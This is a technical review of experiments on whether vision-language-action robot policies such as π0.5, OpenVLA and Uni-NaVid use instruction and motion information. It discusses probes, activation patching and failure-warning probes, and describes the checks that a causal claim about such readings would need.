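Jiang and colleagues tested whether a robot follows an instruction that differs from the one paired with the scene in training. They used LIBERO-Object, where each of ten scenes contains six objects and training pairs each scene with one object to pick up. They kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and changed only the noun in the instruction, for example from "pick up the ketchup" to "pick up the milk". The milk was visible, within reach and familiar from training. They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two policies that also learn to predict video, FastWAM and LingBot-VA.

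| Policy | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% |

On physical robots, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8 percent of trials and GR00T in 94.2 percent.

The wording still affected the policies. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success from 98.2 to 64.9 percent on LIBERO-Object, and from 98.0 to 11.7 percent on LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks share one set of objects and the scene doesn't reveal which task is meant. So π0.5 can use language when the scene doesn't identify the task, and it may ignore the requested object in one suite but not in another.

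To find out whether the new noun affected the computation, the researchers applied each policy's own action readout to its intermediate layers. They recorded one successful rollout per policy. Each time the policy planned new movements, they ran it again on the same image with a different instruction and compared the two readings at the same layer $l$ and denoising step $s$:

$$D_q^{(s,l)}=\frac1d\left\|\hat a_q^{(s,l)}-\hat a_{\text{orig}}^{(s,l)}\right\|^2$$

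Here $q$ is the changed instruction and $d$ is the number of action values compared. Deviations were generally smallest when the instruction named an object outside the scene, larger when it named another visible object, and largest when it was a random sentence.

$D$ measures how far apart two readings are but not in which direction they differ. Suppose the original object is on the left and the original reading is a sideways movement of −0.5. Readings of −0.3 and −0.7 both give a deviation of 0.04, although −0.3 is a little closer to an object on the right, and both would still move the hand left. The random sentences confirm that a large deviation isn't a sign that the policy is following the instruction, since many of them, such as a remark that one object is resting next to another, don't request any movement.

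The deviations also generally grew toward the later denoising steps. Both runs start from the same noise, but after the first step each continues from its own partly denoised action. The difference at step 8 therefore includes differences carried over from the first seven steps, so the growth doesn't show that the instruction matters more in later steps.

Jiang and colleagues warn that these readings are not calibrated predictions of executed actions. If they were, a reading of 0.3 at layer 6 would correspond on average to an executed movement of 0.3. Training doesn't enforce this, because the readout was trained on last-layer vectors. The researchers also never executed the actions computed under the changed instructions, so we can't tell from these runs what the robot would have done. The behavior in the table comes from separate rollouts.

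The researchers then trained linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T to name the requested object, with nearly perfect accuracy. This is not very surprising, because the probes used the average activation over the instruction's tokens, one of which is the noun. They did as well on the models before fine-tuning. The probes show that information about the word "milk" was still present at the positions where it entered the network. Showing that it reached the positions that generate the action would require a probe at those positions.

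Fine-tuning changed how the instruction positions in π0.5 represent their content. Jiang and colleagues split the activations into 12 components, and in every layer they analyzed from the second on, all 12 came to vary more with the scene and less with the requested object. This is consistent with a policy that learned to identify its task from the scene, but they did not intervene on the activations and claim no causal mechanism. Their evidence shows that the third or fourth premise fails, but not where it fails.

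### The same gap in OpenVLA

None of those four policies emits binned tokens. In *STAGE*, Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) ran a similar test on OpenVLA, which does. They changed the target's name in 600 instructions while keeping the image fixed. They counted an action as changed only if the difference was larger than 95 percent of those caused by paraphrases, so about 5 percent of actions would count as changed even if the new name had no more effect than a paraphrase. The figure was 6.8 percent for OpenVLA and 5.7 percent for a version fine-tuned on LIBERO data. It was 42.7 percent for Octo, a smaller open policy, so the threshold was not too strict to detect an effect.

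Another set of instructions described the target by its position relative to a second object. A linear probe on OpenVLA's activations recovered the new target every time, but the action changed in fewer than 10 percent of cases. The probe shows that the information was in the network, which is all *STAGE* concludes from it.

Preliminary patching in the same study also had little effect on OpenVLA's actions. The researchers may have patched the wrong layer, but the effect could also be small because the two instructions led to nearly the same action. In that case, even copying every activation from one run into the other would barely change the action. A patching experiment therefore needs two runs with clearly different outputs.

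### A rotation that the policy encodes but hardly uses

Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *Knocked Off Course*, found such pairs of runs for three policies that follow a person through simulated buildings. One of them, Uni-NaVid, has 7 billion parameters and writes commands such as "left" and "right" as words, so its output is closer to OpenVLA's tokens than a continuous action is. The researchers suddenly turned the robot by a median of 20 degrees, as a bump might, and it had to turn back to recover.

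A linear probe could often decode the direction of this rotation at the last prompt position, from which Uni-NaVid predicts its first command word. The researchers trained the probe on undisturbed driving and tested it in buildings it had not seen. They used only rotations that did not follow a turn command, so the probe could not get the direction from the robot's own steering.

The information would have been useful. In a separate test, a sudden rotation moved the person out of view. A scripted controller given the true direction brought the person back into view and resumed following within 20 steps in 87 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the set of buildings. A controller that guessed the direction did so in 50 to 55 percent of cases, and Uni-NaVid did so in 47 to 60 percent.

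To test whether the policy used the decoded direction, the researchers rendered each episode again with the rotation reversed. All earlier images stayed identical, pixel for pixel. They then copied activations from this mirrored run into the original one. Let $T$ be the log-probability of "left" minus that of "right". In each event $e$, mirroring the rotation changes $T$ by $D_e$, and the patch changes it by $\Delta_e$. The share of the mirror's effect that a patch carries is

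$$M=\frac{\sum_e \operatorname{sign}(D_e)\,\Delta_e}{\sum_e |D_e|}$$

Suppose mirroring changes $T$ by +2 in one event and by −1 in another. A patch that changes $T$ by +0.1 and −0.05 carries $0.15/3=5$ percent. A patch that changes $T$ by +0.5 in both events carries nothing because the two contributions cancel, so an edit that pushes the robot left equally in both events scores zero, regardless of its strength.

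The most informative patch changes only what the probe reads. If $g$ is the probe's direction, $h$ the original vector and $h'$ the mirrored one, the patched vector is

$$h+\frac{g\cdot(h'-h)}{\|g\|^2}\,g$$

The probe now gives the mirrored answer, and the part of the vector orthogonal to $g$ is unchanged. The researchers also did the reverse, copying the whole vector except its component along $g$. The table shows Uni-NaVid's results in three sets of buildings, at the layer where the probe performed best.

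| Buildings | Layer | Probe accuracy | Effect of the whole vector | Decoded direction alone | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matterport3D | 16 | 74.1% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 23.7% |
| HM3D | 21 | 70.6% | 68.9% | 0.6% | 68.2% |
| HSSD | 21 | 63.4% | 71.3% | 0.0% | 71.2% |

The decoded direction carried less than 3 percent of the effect across all layers and all three policies. When the person was out of view in both versions, so that only the scene's motion indicated which way to turn, the decoded direction carried at most 5 percent at the final layer.

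Several controls support the negative result for Uni-NaVid. Copying all positions from the current image onward transferred the whole effect, so the patching code worked. Rerunning the policy without edits reproduced the recorded decisions. The researchers also patched 20 random directions at each layer, with changes of the same length as those along the decoded direction. In Matterport3D, the random directions transferred between −0.2 and 0.3 percent of the effect on average, and the decoded direction transferred 0.2 percent. In HM3D, the decoded direction was slightly above the random range, so its effect there may be real, but it is tiny.

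The same test is less informative for LightNav-0, whose probe was the most accurate (93.8 percent in Matterport3D). At the layer where the probe was most accurate, copying the *whole* vector at the decision position carried only 2.2 percent of the effect. The information that determined the turn was still at other positions, so no direction within that vector could have carried much.

Uni-NaVid responded mostly to the person's position in the image, which mirroring also changes. In Matterport3D, an image column containing the person accounted for 2.5 times as much of the effect as a background column. Image content alone can also carry information about the rotation's direction. A probe that used only the current image's tokens, before the language model had processed them, was right in 30 percent of Matterport3D cases. This result is informative because reversing the probe's answers would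 make it right 70 percent of the time. A single image contains no motion, and Zlotnikov and colleagues attribute the result to image content that correlates with the side of the rotation.

The result doesn't rule out every use of the rotation, as the researchers acknowledge. A probe's weights form the direction that best predicts a label, but the later layers may use the same information along another direction or from a nonlinear combination of several. Erasing the decoded direction from several layers gave a similar result, though, changing the share of correct turns by at most one percentage point.

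The policy could also learn to use its motion without relying on the originally decoded direction. In one version, the researchers fine-tuned Uni-NaVid to write down its own motion and the person's side before it wrote a command. When they swapped "left" and "right" in these statements after the policy suddenly lost sight of the person, the first turn reversed in 68 to 84 percent of events. The originally decoded direction still carried less than 1 percent of the mirror's effect when the person was out of view, so a study that examined only this direction would have missed the change.

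### Activations that precede a failure

A decoded quantity can also be useful without causing the policy's actions. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained probes to recognize the steps before OpenVLA fails. They recorded the activations $f_i(x)$, which are the input to the last matrix of a feed-forward block and weight its value vectors. Häon and colleagues overwrote some of these activations to steer the robot, but Mahato and Ren only read them.

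They kept one vector per control step, from the last pass that generates an action token. With seven tokens, this should be the pass for the gripper token, so the probe may partly be decoding the six tokens the policy has already generated.

The policy attempted five LIBERO-10 tasks 20 times each. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced its successes from 57 to 17 out of 100. A logistic probe, a linear probe that outputs a probability, then scored each step of the failed episodes. The researchers evaluated the probe using AUROC, the chance that a step shortly before a failure gets a higher score than a step from the comparison group. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5.

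| Test at layer 16 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Failed episodes with a covered image | 0.972 |
| Failed episodes with a shifted image (camera jitter), same probe | 0.689 |
| Disagreement between actions for slightly shifted images, no probe | 0.496 |

Mahato and Ren describe the 0.972 as retrospective separability, not prediction. The probe's training and test runs shared tasks, starting states and a random seed, so a test episode could closely repeat a training episode. Keeping each episode entirely in training or test would not prevent this if a second run recreates the same episode. The labels are also uncertain, because simple rules for drops, wrong objects and stalled progress set the time of failure without a manual check, and the logger deleted these events if the robot later succeeded. Mahato and Ren also trained the probe to recognize the last 20 steps before a failure but evaluated it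 on the last 15.

The camera-jitter result makes it less likely that the probe only detects a black rectangle, but it may still respond to poor image quality in general or to how far the task has progressed. The jitter episodes shared their tasks, starting states and seed with the training runs, so 0.689 does not estimate how well the probe would work in new situations.

When used as an alarm, the layer-16 probe issued an average of 3.32 warnings per episode with undisturbed images. The threshold partly explains this number. The researchers set it at the 95th percentile of scores from those same runs, so one in twenty steps exceeded it by construction, and two in a row triggered a warning. Some warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of the 100 ordinary episodes with undisturbed images. But although the probe had an AUROC of 0.972 in the main test, an operator would face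 several alarms per episode.

The activations may also reflect a failure that is already under way. If the gripper has missed the pot, the next images show an empty gripper, and the activations encode that. Changing them would not put the pot in the gripper. Mahato and Ren say that a causal claim would need an intervention on a feature found in training tasks. The intervention would have to change actions and outcomes on held-out tasks in the predicted direction, and random edits of equal size would have to not do so.

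### Checks for a reading from a binned policy

Suppose layer 15 of OpenVLA decodes to bin 158 when the cup is on the right and to bin 60 when it is on the left. Three checks would test whether this information helps determine the robot's movement.

The researcher takes $u=w_{158}-w_{60}$, the direction that separates the two bins, and replaces only the component along $u$ with its value from the other scene. To rule out the possibility that any disturbance of this size would redirect the arm, the researcher repeats the experiment with random directions of equal length as a baseline.

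For a lens direction this baseline is easier to beat than for a probe. Anything added along $u$ changes the difference between the two logits directly, even if no later layer responds to it. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions has only about 1 percent of that direct effect on average. A stricter test compares the measured change with the direct effect, which the researcher can calculate in advance:

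$$\frac1s\,u\cdot(h'-h)$$

Suppose the logit lens predicts that an edit will change the logit difference by 0.8. A measured change of 0.1 means later layers cancel most of the edit's effect, while a change of 3 means they amplify it. If the change is about 0.8, the edited content reaches the output, but there is no sign that later layers compute anything from it.

When patching between two scenes, the scenes should differ only in the cup's position, with the same arm pose, lighting and instruction. If the arm's pose also differs, it could explain a successful transfer. Even closely matched scenes can differ in two ways, as with the mirrored rotation that also moved the person, and the researcher then needs narrower patches or selected cases to separate the two. A successful transfer between matched scenes rules out the possibility that the layer's content merely accompanies the movement.

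*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) scores an activation patch by comparing a single number from the output with and without the copied activation. On OpenVLA, that number should be a difference between logits, because the executed bin changes only when another bin's logit becomes the highest. Each combination of layer and position needs its own forward pass, so covering the 224 lens readings of one control step takes 224 patched passes per pair of scenes, and more if the researcher also patches activations at the instruction tokens. For the later action dimensions, the researcher should hold the earlier action tokens fixed.

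It also helps to run the patch in both directions, as Zlotnikov and colleagues did for attention heads and other components. Copying content from the changed run into the original run measures how much of the change it can produce, while copying the original content into the changed run measures how much of the change disappears. Patching a layer could produce the change in the first direction but not remove it in the second if other positions carry the same information.

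A patch at one control step shows what the policy would do next, but in a closed-loop rollout the policy may correct a small change when the next image arrives. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* reconstructs the hand's path from the predicted commands, which measures the intended motion without these corrections. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* counts an SAE feature as a mechanism only if it has the same effect when injected and in a rollout.

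The rollouts need a score for motion as well as for task success, because an edit can lower success by damaging the policy in some general way, and it can change motion in the expected direction without helping the task. After rotations that gradually turned the person out of view, OmTrackVLA, the third policy in *Knocked Off Course*, made its first turn in the correct direction in 76 percent of cases but caught up with the person in only 30 percent. For the reading at layer 15, the edit is expected to send the hand toward the other side and make the robot pick up a cup placed there. The scene needs a cup on each side, since with only one cup a successful edit would send the hand to an empty spot.
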